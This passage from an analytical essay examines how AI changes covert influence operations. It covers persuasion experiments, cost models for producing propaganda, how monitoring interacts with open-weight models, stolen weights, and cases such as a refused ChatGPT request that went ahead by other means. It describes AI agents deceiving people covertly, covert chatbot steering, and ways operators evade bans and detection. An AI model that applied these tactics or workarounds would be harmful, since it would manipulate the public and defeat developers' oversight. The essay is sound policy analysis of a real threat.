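Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments with 3,996 Americans that models permitted to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. The models that promoted conspiracies had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards. An operator might therefore persuade someone of a claim without getting them to spread it, and most successful campaigns have relied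 on other people spreading their material.

The 2026 study also tested behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may decide differently about larger sums, which seems right. Attitudes may also be a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the fact-heavy conversations that change attitudes most were less effective at getting people to act.

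Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Model size, post-training and prompting

A frontier model's added value for persuasion depends on how much better it persuades than a free model the operator has tuned for the job. The 2025 experiments with 19 models provide the best evidence because they varied the model, its training and its instructions separately.

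| Change | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.19 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| The same method, closed models | 0.63 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations, open-weight models | 0.26 (not significant) |
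| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, the training that shapes how a finished base model behaves. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 at 10.5 or xAI's Grok 3 at 9.1, although both are probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o tested are thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's changes to post-training increased persuasiveness by more than the estimated gain from using 100 times as much computation.

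Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make free models more persuasive. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, called a reward model, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. They had trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far each participant's view had moved. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

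The largest Llama model in the study took about 50 times as much computation to train as the small one. On the researchers' fitted line, that difference corresponds to about 2.7 points, so choosing among replies helped the small model about as much as training it with 50 times the computation would.

However, the reward model used with the small model was itself a frontier model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. An operator would need similar access or an open-weight model trained to do the same job, an option the experiment did not test. The operator would also need the data. Collecting 56,283 conversations would cost roughly £170,000, which is easily affordable for a state but not for most lone activists. This estimate assumes £3 in fees per conversation, about what the 2026 study paid for 15 minutes of someone's time.

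The small model also matched only the older, August version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was about 3 points ahead of the small model, though this comparison is rough because the results come from different experiments. The frontier model's marginal uplift over the tuned free model was therefore zero with the August version and perhaps 3 points with the March one. Operators could also have tuned the closed model for persuasion, but the gain was much smaller.

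Prompting can make a model more persuasive, whichever model is used and whoever uses it. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. This instruction also worked better than telling the model to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Tailoring messages to the person made little difference, and no method of doing so added more than 1 point. This is a reason to doubt that GoLaxy's profiles of social media users would make its messages much more convincing, although the profiles could still help an operator choose whom to contact.

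The methods that increased persuasion usually made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more convincing. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the best model, prompt and training could shift people's views by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims false. A propagandist would not mind the errors, but they would give fact-checkers false claims to rebut.

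These experiments ended in May 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Results differed even among frontier developers, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. This study and the 2026 contest with debaters tested only models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so neither measured how far the best Chinese open-weight models trail them at persuasion. The older results suggest a gap of a few points at most, some of which an operator could close with better prompts and a reward model.

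### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In most of these experiments, people had a conversation designed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion over a much longer period. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

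Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Participants could therefore be persuaded on this policy, and neither their stubbornness nor the choice of policy can explain why the hidden persuasion had so little effect.

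This experiment is the most relevant to the worry that a state might secretly steer a chatbot people use every day. A covert chatbot can argue for its side only when the subject comes up, and it can't argue forcefully without revealing its bias. The 1-point average therefore reflects both how often the subject came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Telling models to argue for a side made them much more persuasive, while conversations that only provided information had no detectable effect.

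Conversations seem to persuade when they stay on the subject long enough to present a lot of evidence, which a chatbot that hides its aim can rarely do. Openness itself probably doesn't explain the difference. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, but removing its facts and counterarguments did. Education may still help people resist, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief intervention gave some protection.

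A 1-point effect could still matter if it applied to votes and to everyone who uses a popular chatbot, since Clinton lost Wisconsin by 0.77 points. But few states control a chatbot that is popular abroad. A state that can only plant articles for chatbots to find, as the Pravda network does, has much less influence over each answer than the researchers had.

Most influence operations argue openly but hide who is speaking, as when someone posing as a farmer attacks the treaty in a Facebook group. If a real farmer replies and the two debate for fifteen minutes, the result might be closer to that of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues did not test fake personas, groups of accounts that back each other up, invented news stories, or friendships that an impostor builds over months.

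Hidden steering may also work better when people have no firm opinion and ask the chatbot for advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book with either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Chatbots that promoted the sponsored books nearly tripled how often people chose them. Books came up in every conversation because choosing one was the whole task. The closest political equivalent might be a voter who asks a chatbot about an obscure ballot measure.

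### From the laboratory to the field

The participants in the contest with debaters earned about £12 an hour and typically talked for 14 minutes. Few people will do that unpaid. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, cites a figure that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how some American campaigns tried AI text conversations before the 2026 midterm elections. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that in one campaign, 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more.

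If a conversation moves people by 13 points, but only 1.7 per cent of those contacted by text have one, the average shift across everyone contacted is about 0.2 points. Switching to a model that is 3 points more persuasive would add about 0.05 points. These estimates assume that people who reply to a text are as easy to persuade as paid participants. They may be easier or harder to persuade. For example, people who enjoy arguing about politics might reply more often but change their views less.

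The people in experiments have also agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them, either to inform them or to change their minds. They judged outreach more harshly when it came from an AI and when it aimed to persuade. A legitimate campaign that admits it uses AI faces this harsher judgment, while an influence operation avoids it by lying, at least until someone exposes the account.

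An experiment on Reddit came closer to a real covert operation. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Linch reports that the AI accounts were better at changing minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's users. The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The study suggests that an AI with a false identity can persuade real people outside a paid survey, but people on that forum had asked for arguments, unlike farmers in a local Facebook group.

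In most experiments nobody contradicts the chatbot, whereas in an election the opposing campaign, journalists and friends all do. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory. An operation will therefore probably do better in places with few independent news outlets, or on subjects nobody else is discussing, than one would predict for a contested election from the experiments' average results on well-covered issues.

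Because persuasion fades, an operator who persuades people in spring may lose most of the effect by an autumn election. Waiting until the last few weeks avoids the fading, but that is when ordinary campaign contact changes votes least. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but nobody has tested this.

Tadepalli offers the midterm results as evidence that AI persuasion has not worked outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans, and Democrats then beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election and most of the money paid for advertisements, not conversations. The low reply rate is more informative, and it helps explain how AI can beat champion debaters in an experiment while most of the operations that AI companies have exposed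 drew little attention.

### What it costs to persuade one person

The cost of persuading someone includes the cost of getting their attention:

Cost per person persuaded = (cost of starting a conversation + cost of running the model) ÷ share of people persuaded

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading a voter in American political campaigns, using two survey experiments and a simulation of real-world outreach. They counted both whether voters received a message and whether they accepted it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives their result as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Chen and colleagues also judged that traditional methods were much easier to scale up.

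If Project Lakhta had spent its entire reported budget of $1.25 million a month on persuading Americans, at those prices it would have persuaded about 12,500 a month by traditional methods, or roughly 17,000 to 26,000 with chatbots. A real covert operation would probably do worse, because it can't openly buy advertising or voter lists as a domestic campaign can, and it loses accounts whenever a platform catches it. The estimate predates the most persuasive AI systems of 2026, which would lower the cost if an operator could get people to talk to them.

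An example with invented prices shows how much a better model could save. Suppose getting one person into a conversation costs $6, running the model costs 5 cents, and the model persuades 10 of every 100 people.

| Invented scenario | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|
| Starting point | $60.50 |
| The model costs nothing to run | $60.00 |
| A better model persuades 12 in 100 | $50.42 |
| Attention costs half as much | $30.50 |

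Using a cheaper model saves almost nothing on the cost of changing one person's mind. A model that persuades a fifth more people cuts that cost by about a sixth, and halving the price of attention cuts it by half. These figures are for people who have changed their minds by the end of the conversation. If only a seventh of the effect lasts several months, as in the 2026 study, each lasting change would cost about seven times as much, or more than $400 at the starting prices.

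## What AI saves a propagandist and where the bottleneck lies

An influence operation has to pay to produce its material and to get it in front of people. AI makes the material cheaper to produce. How much that helps depends on how much of the budget went to writing and whether the operators can use the savings to reach more people.

### The cost of a post

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled what it costs a propagandist to write short social media posts, leaving out accounts and distribution. A propagandist who needs n posts can pay people to write them, use a company's model, or run a private copy of an open-weight model:

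Human writers: cost = n × w/L

Company's model: cost = (n/p₁) × (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ)

Private copy: cost = (n/p₂) × (w/(αL) + IC) + FC

| Symbol | Meaning | Values Musser used |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can prompt a model and check a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
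| p₁, p₂ | Share of drafts good enough to post, from the company's model and the private copy | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| λ | Chance that the company detects misuse, per draft | Varied |
| P | Cost of getting round a ban | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |
| FC | One-off cost of getting a private model ready | $600 or $4.6 million |

The wage and quota ranges come from job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, a later Russian operation whose staff had to write 200 comments a shift. Musser drew random values from these ranges 10,000 times. A human-written post cost 44 cents on average, with a low of 6 cents and a high of $1.91.

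When a model writes the drafts, a person still checks each one. Getting one usable post takes 1/p drafts on average, so AI is cheaper than human writers when:

(w/(αL) + IC)/p < w/L

Running the model costs so little that this condition is roughly p > 1/α. If someone can check six drafts in the time it takes to write one post, AI saves money once more than one draft in six is usable. Across Musser's draws, the threshold averaged 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 51. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from α, which Musser had to estimate from programmers who used AI to complete code.

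If 75 per cent of drafts are usable, AI cuts the cost of writing by about two-thirds. That saves about $3 million on 10 million posts (interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). Few known campaigns are that large. Musser estimated the size of the covert state campaigns in data that Twitter had released by December 2021, and only those linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded 10 million posts. Russia's had about 5 million, although the data left out a lot of activity. On 5 million posts, the saving would be about $1.5 million, equal to five weeks of Project Lakhta's reported budget.

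### Monitoring when free models exist

A company can make its AI more expensive for propagandists by banning their accounts. In Musser's cost model, each ban costs the operator about $7 in staff time. If the operator's only alternative is human writers, the company would have to detect misuse in about 4 per cent of drafts before the AI stopped being worth using. A detection rate below 0.1 per cent makes almost no difference.

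Open-weight models make monitoring much less effective, because an operator will put up with bans only while they cost less than switching to a free model. Monitoring can therefore never cost the operator more than the company's model was worth to it over the free one:

Maximum cost of monitoring = n × (w/(αL) + IC) × (1/p₂ − 1/p₁)

This is also the marginal uplift from the company's model, measured in money saved on writing. Suppose 75 per cent of its drafts are usable, compared with 70 per cent from a free model. With the averages of Musser's ranges, the formula gives about $96,000 on 10 million posts, or about a cent per post. The paper reports $740,000 for this case, with an upper bound of $3 million. That looks like a mistake, since no combination of inputs within its ranges gives more than about $930,000. Elsewhere the paper puts the cost below $250,000 even when the free model is 10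 per cent less reliable. On any of these average estimates, most of the saving comes from using AI at all rather than from using the better model.

Musser's summary for CSET suggests that an AI company may need to detect only about 1 per cent of propagandists' drafts to make them switch to open-weight models. The company would then have stopped the misuse of its own service, but it could no longer observe the operation.

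Small campaigns have less reason to switch to a free model, because they spread the set-up cost over fewer posts. If $600 of further training makes a free model as reliable as a commercial one whose developer detects 0.1 per cent of misuse, the free model becomes cheaper only after about 130,000 posts. Convenience probably matters too. Musser points out that propagandists may choose the easiest tool even when it costs more, which might help explain why Chinese operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026.

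### Training a model for propaganda

A state could also train its own model. Musser compared a free model that produces usable drafts 85 per cent of the time after $600 of tuning with a perfectly reliable one that costs $4.6 million to train, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost. Training from scratch became cheaper only after about 410 million posts, with an interval from 82 million to 1.1 billion.

Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media comments a year. At that volume, it could in principle recover the cost of training its own model in a year. But many separate officials write those comments, and no single office would save enough to justify the expense. A better free model would also probably appear before the investment paid off. Musser concludes that states have little economic reason to train models in secret mainly for influence operations.

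That conclusion does not apply to a country whose companies train capable models for other reasons, as China's do. A propagandist there can use a domestic model without having to justify the cost of training it.

### What has changed since 2023

The most expensive commercial model in Musser's estimates was GPT-4 at its 2023 price, about a quarter of a cent for a short post. Text of that quality is now much cheaper, but this hardly affects the total because most of the cost was the reviewer's time. The figures below use the averages of Musser's ranges.

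| How the operator produces posts | Cost per usable post | Saving on 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 44.0 cents | None |
| AI drafts, 75% usable, a person checks each | 13.4 cents | $3.1 million |
| The same, but the model costs nothing to run | 11.8 cents | $3.2 million |
| AI drafts at 2023 prices, all usable, a person checks each | 10.1 cents | $3.4 million |
| AI posts at 2023 prices with no human check | 1.2 cents | $4.3 million |

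Once three-quarters of drafts are usable, improving reliability until every draft is usable saves only another 3 cents a post. The largest remaining saving comes from eliminating the reviewer.

Some operators have apparently started to do that. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to run campaigns with minimal human involvement. According to US officials and security researchers, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. They ran on Chinese open-weight models, usually with the safeguards turned off.

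If free models can already post without supervision, a frontier model can save at most about another cent per post. It could still write better posts, but Musser's cost model leaves out that benefit, so AI is worth more than the savings in the table to an operator who writes in a foreign language.

The other inputs are old or uncertain. The wage and quota figures date from 2014 to 2022 and come almost entirely from Russian operations. An operator that pays higher wages would save more.

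### From money saved to people reached

Suppose a campaign has $1,000,000 and spends 40 per cent of it on content and the rest on distribution. If AI cuts the cost of content by 70 per cent and the operators keep publishing the same amount, content costs $120,000 instead of $400,000. If they put the $280,000 they save into distribution, the distribution budget rises from $600,000 to $880,000, or by 47 per cent.

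Suppose too that reaching one person costs 10 cents and that the campaign changes the mind of one in every thousand people it reaches. That rate is close to the best estimate for ordinary campaign contact late in an American general election.

| Invented assumption about reach | People reached | People persuaded | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6,000,000 | 6,000 | None |
| Reach grows in proportion to spending | 8,800,000 | 8,800 | 47% |
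| Reach grows with the square root of spending | 7,270,000 | 7,270 | 21% |
| The operators cannot buy any more reach | 6,000,000 | 6,000 | 0% |
| Reach grows in proportion, and AI also makes it 30% cheaper | 12,570,000 | 12,570 | 110% |

The square-root case is plausible because operators reach the cheapest audiences first, starting with the local groups that are easiest to join. Later spending often reaches people who have already seen the material. If platforms remove new accounts as fast as operators create them, the operators may be unable to buy any more reach.

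The result also depends heavily on the share of the budget that went on content. If s is that share and c is the proportion by which AI cuts content costs, the distribution budget grows by:

s × c/(1 − s)

If content takes 10 per cent of the budget instead of 40, the same AI lets the propagandist spend only 8 per cent more on distribution. Musser thinks maintaining accounts often costs more than producing content, so 40 per cent may be too high.

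A frontier model adds little more than a free one if it only makes content cheaper. Suppose the frontier model cuts content costs by 75 per cent and the free model cuts them by 70 per cent. The difference frees up another $20,000, about 2 per cent of what operators using the free model already spend on distribution. A frontier model could add far more if it made reaching an audience cheaper.

### The argument that demand sets the limit

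*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that a larger supply of misinformation will have little effect on how much of it people see. The internet already contains a great deal of misinformation that nobody reads. Anyone who wants it can find it for free, yet the average user sees very little. A small group of people, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consume most of it. AI doesn't make anyone else want misinformation or give people more time to read it.

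They make a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved misinformation. Reliable outlets can also use AI, and people see far more of their work. For misinformation to gain an advantage, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. In a later paper, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and found that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen.

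The evidence supports most of this argument for articles on obscure websites such as LKM's, which had almost no audience. But limited attention alone doesn't prove it, because a propagandist can take readers from other sources. The argument therefore depends on the claim that people mostly see what they already want to see. That claim is less convincing for a post about the local water supply in a farmers' group, whose members may read it without looking for anything political.

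Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies. They set aside chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, an idea that was speculative in 2023. It is less speculative now, since Anthropic has described operators who used Claude to impersonate an activist in live conversations with his contacts.

### The argument that AI changes distribution

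*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that AI could make distribution itself more effective. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms.

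In the treaty campaign, each agent might pose as a different farmer and spend months discussing crop prices before mentioning the military base. Platforms often find fake networks by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so a varied group might survive longer. Each account would then reach more people for the money spent on creating it. The agents could also look for receptive groups, test many versions of a message and repeat the ones that spread.

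A swarm could also create a false impression of agreement. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people respond more to what their peers seem to believe than to evidence. Forty accounts posing as unconnected neighbours, all worried about the water, might therefore persuade someone who would not be persuaded by a single article.

The paper presents these harms as conditional and notes that people may respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets. Its main historical example is the Internet Research Agency, whose audience was concentrated among a few users. The paper cites this concentration to illustrate the limits of human-run operations, but limited demand could also explain it, since the most exposed users were largely strong Republicans. In that case, a swarm might only have shown the same people more posts.

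The demand argument applies much less to harassment, because a harassment campaign can work with only one reader, who doesn't have to want the material. Thousands of AI agents could send abuse to one journalist, adapting to each reply, until the journalist stopped writing.

There is still little evidence from real swarms. Frenkel and colleagues describe the agent campaigns of 2026 as crude, and opening accounts quickly doesn't mean that real people will follow them. Two Six Technologies found that fake accounts on X had started posting less and behaving more like people, which fits the idea that operators now care more about whether an account survives than how much it posts. If AI caused those changes, it is already helping with distribution, though probably not much, since most of the accounts still drew little engagement.

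### Other ways to get attention

Chatbots may give propagandists a cheaper way to reach an audience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video from October 2026 that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour is already paying attention, so the propagandist doesn't have to buy that attention. According to GDI, 60 per cent of searches end without a click, so many people never see the page behind an answer.

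Some campaigns may not need to persuade anyone. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, two Clemson University researchers discuss Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads fabricated stories about President Zelensky. Their team followed the stories through social media and into Google searches to measure whether the campaign changed what people talked about. For an operator with that aim, reaching people matters more than persuading them, so the gain in reach from the invented budget would be valuable even if nobody changed their mind.

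DiResta's position is between the two camps, since she treats the effect on public opinion as an open question. The October 2026 essay opens with the Iranian propagandists who used Claude for planning. This could save them a lot of office work even if it brought in no additional readers.

### A simulated campaign

Researchers can't ethically release a swarm on a real platform, so some run simulations instead. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network of 10,000 citizens, each with a persona and a set of accounts to follow. It then added 1,000 accounts run by AI operators, which took instructions from a hidden manager. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the population to adapting the message and evaluating the result.

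When a simulated citizen encounters a post, a language model judges whether the post is relevant, which side it takes and how persuasive it is. A fixed formula combines those ratings with the citizen's trust in the source and the number of times the citizen has seen the post. The result moves the citizen's opinion up or down a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each simulation again with the same citizens and rules but no operators, and calculated:

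Lift = change in average opinion with operators − change without operators

Lift is positive when opinion moved the way the operators wanted, even if they wanted to lower something. Over 13 matched pairs of runs, the lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia, 0.132 for support for eating insects and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions. All three results were statistically significant, but this shows only that the simulation behaves consistently.

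The simulation is weak evidence about real people because Olejnik and colleagues chose the formula that turns a persuasive post into a change of opinion. They also made distribution easy. Operators ran one in every eleven accounts, and about half of the simulated citizens interacted with them. The researchers leave platform moderation and rival campaigns to future work. In the reported simulations, the same model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote the propaganda and judged how persuasive it was. The researchers say their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

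The lift compares a campaign with no campaign, so it would not measure what AI adds even if the citizens were perfectly realistic. A more useful experiment would give one group of operators a frontier model and another a free one, or limit some operators to the speed of human writers. The framework could support such a test, since the researchers have already tried it with several models.

### Which actors save most

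In Musser's model, operators who pay high wages save the most per post. With the other inputs at their midpoints and 75 per cent of drafts usable, AI saves about 6 cents a post at the lowest wage in the range and 48 cents at the highest. A French agency such as LKM, which published in about 20 languages, would probably have saved more per item than a Russian troll farm if it would otherwise have hired writers for each language.

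Contractors also have a strong incentive to adopt AI, because a firm with a fixed fee can keep whatever it saves. Musser cites public contracts showing that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. One would expect a firm like GoLaxy, the Chinese company whose documents leaked, to adopt AI early. Government departments may be slower, because managers have little reason to replace writers with software if their department's status depends on the size of its staff.

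AI saves very little for operators who already copy or automate their posts. Many of the Egyptian and Saudi accounts in Twitter's data automatically posted verses from the Quran, which took almost no effort to produce. For a lone activist, AI mainly saves time. Someone who can write 15 posts an hour could instead check 90 AI drafts an hour and get about 67 usable posts, but would still need accounts that people follow.

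States with established outlets may save a smaller share of their budgets, since they also pay for studios, transmitters and staff. But they can spend the savings better. In Bangui, for example, money saved on scripts could pay for more deals like the one that put the operators' material on the national broadcaster.

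## What stolen model weights would add

Most of the savings in Musser's cost model come from having any decent AI model, which an operator can get without stealing one. Stolen weights therefore matter only for what they add beyond the alternatives. An operator can hide its identity and use a commercial service, run an open-weight model privately, or use a model built in its own country. It can also benefit from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities.

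### The alternatives to theft

| Source of the model | Capability | Who can see the work | Refusals | Main costs | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised commercial account | Frontier, except for models the developer restricts | The developer and any reseller | Vary widely by developer | Fees, false identities, new accounts after bans | An ordinary computer |
| Open-weight model run privately | Roughly 3 to 10 months behind, depending on the test | Nobody outside | Often few, and further training can remove them | Running the model | A laptop for small models, a large server for the biggest |
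| Domestic company's service | In China, a few months behind | The company, and sometimes a foreign developer | Strict on local political taboos | Fees | An ordinary computer |
| Distilled model | Between the original student model and its teacher | The teacher's developer, while collection lasts | The teacher's safeguards do not carry over | Large numbers of exchanges, then training | A training cluster |
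| Stolen frontier weights | Frontier at the time of the theft | Nobody outside | Further training can remove them | The theft, then running the model | Probably at least one large server |

Disguised accounts are cheap, but an operator has to keep regaining access after bans. Anthropic reports that the Bangladeshi operator who invented news for the Awami League rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In a biology case, Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, and the platform's operator was back within days. Resellers can be a bigger risk to an operator than bans. One group advertised discounted access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details. Other resellers save and sell their customers' conversations.

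A domestic service may not be private either. Anthropic found that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had been secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude. One of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and another was working with data from a Russian defence agency. Both thought they were using a Chinese model, but an American company could read what they typed. An agency that wants privacy has to run the weights on its own machines, wherever the model comes from.

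### How far open-weight models lag

The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

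Other estimates of the lag vary by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months in cyber, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By the newsletter Interconnects' estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, cut the general lag to perhaps three to five months.

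*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models to public tests, on purpose or by accident. If so, the private figure is closer to what an operator would notice. None of these benchmarks measures propaganda, and the persuasion experiments suggest that the free models trail by a few points at most on that task.

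The biggest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which barely fits in the memory of a server with eight 192-gigabyte chips. Assuming each chip rents for $5 an hour, that server costs about $29,000 a month.

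A state can easily afford this, but a contractor might not want to. Rybar, the Russian media brand, budgeted up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious campaign it proposed in Africa, and the server would use up more than half of that. Kimi K3 users can avoid the expense by paying a hosting company for each request, because many customers share the same machines. Thieves have no legitimate host for a stolen model, so they would have to buy servers or hope that a cloud company doesn't look at what they run.

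### What went ahead after ChatGPT refused

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user wanted fake accounts to attack her, emails from invented foreign residents complaining about her stance on immigration, and posts that stirred up anger about living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes what happened next.

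About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently started without ChatGPT's help. The report covered most of the themes in the original plan and named a hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont", that the operators had launched. OpenAI found the hashtag on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, next to memes that its models did not appear to have made. The most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

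So the refusal did not stop the campaign, and delayed it by about two weeks at most. It is less clear what replaced ChatGPT. According to the user's reports, teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, and people may have written the final plan themselves.

The first version of the hashtag was awkward Japanese, and in November the operators apparently switched to a more idiomatic one. A frontier model would probably have caught the problem on the first day, but the video with the corrected hashtag did no better than the one it replaced.

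The Takaichi campaign was part of what the user called "cyber special operations". One report claimed 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 per cent, received more than 300 shares or comments. With so many staff and so little engagement, the organisation isn't short of text.

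Some of its other tactics may have worked better. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account but could not confirm why. Operators also spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for another dissident, Jie Lijian, and allegedly posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a third. These tactics mostly require persistence and a willingness to frighten people, which a stolen model would not supply.

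The same OpenAI report describes an operator linked to Rybar who had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers. One batch is a tiny sample, but the same model wrote all the posts from the same prompt, so writing quality can hardly explain a 2,600-fold difference in views.

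### What GoLaxy built from domestic parts

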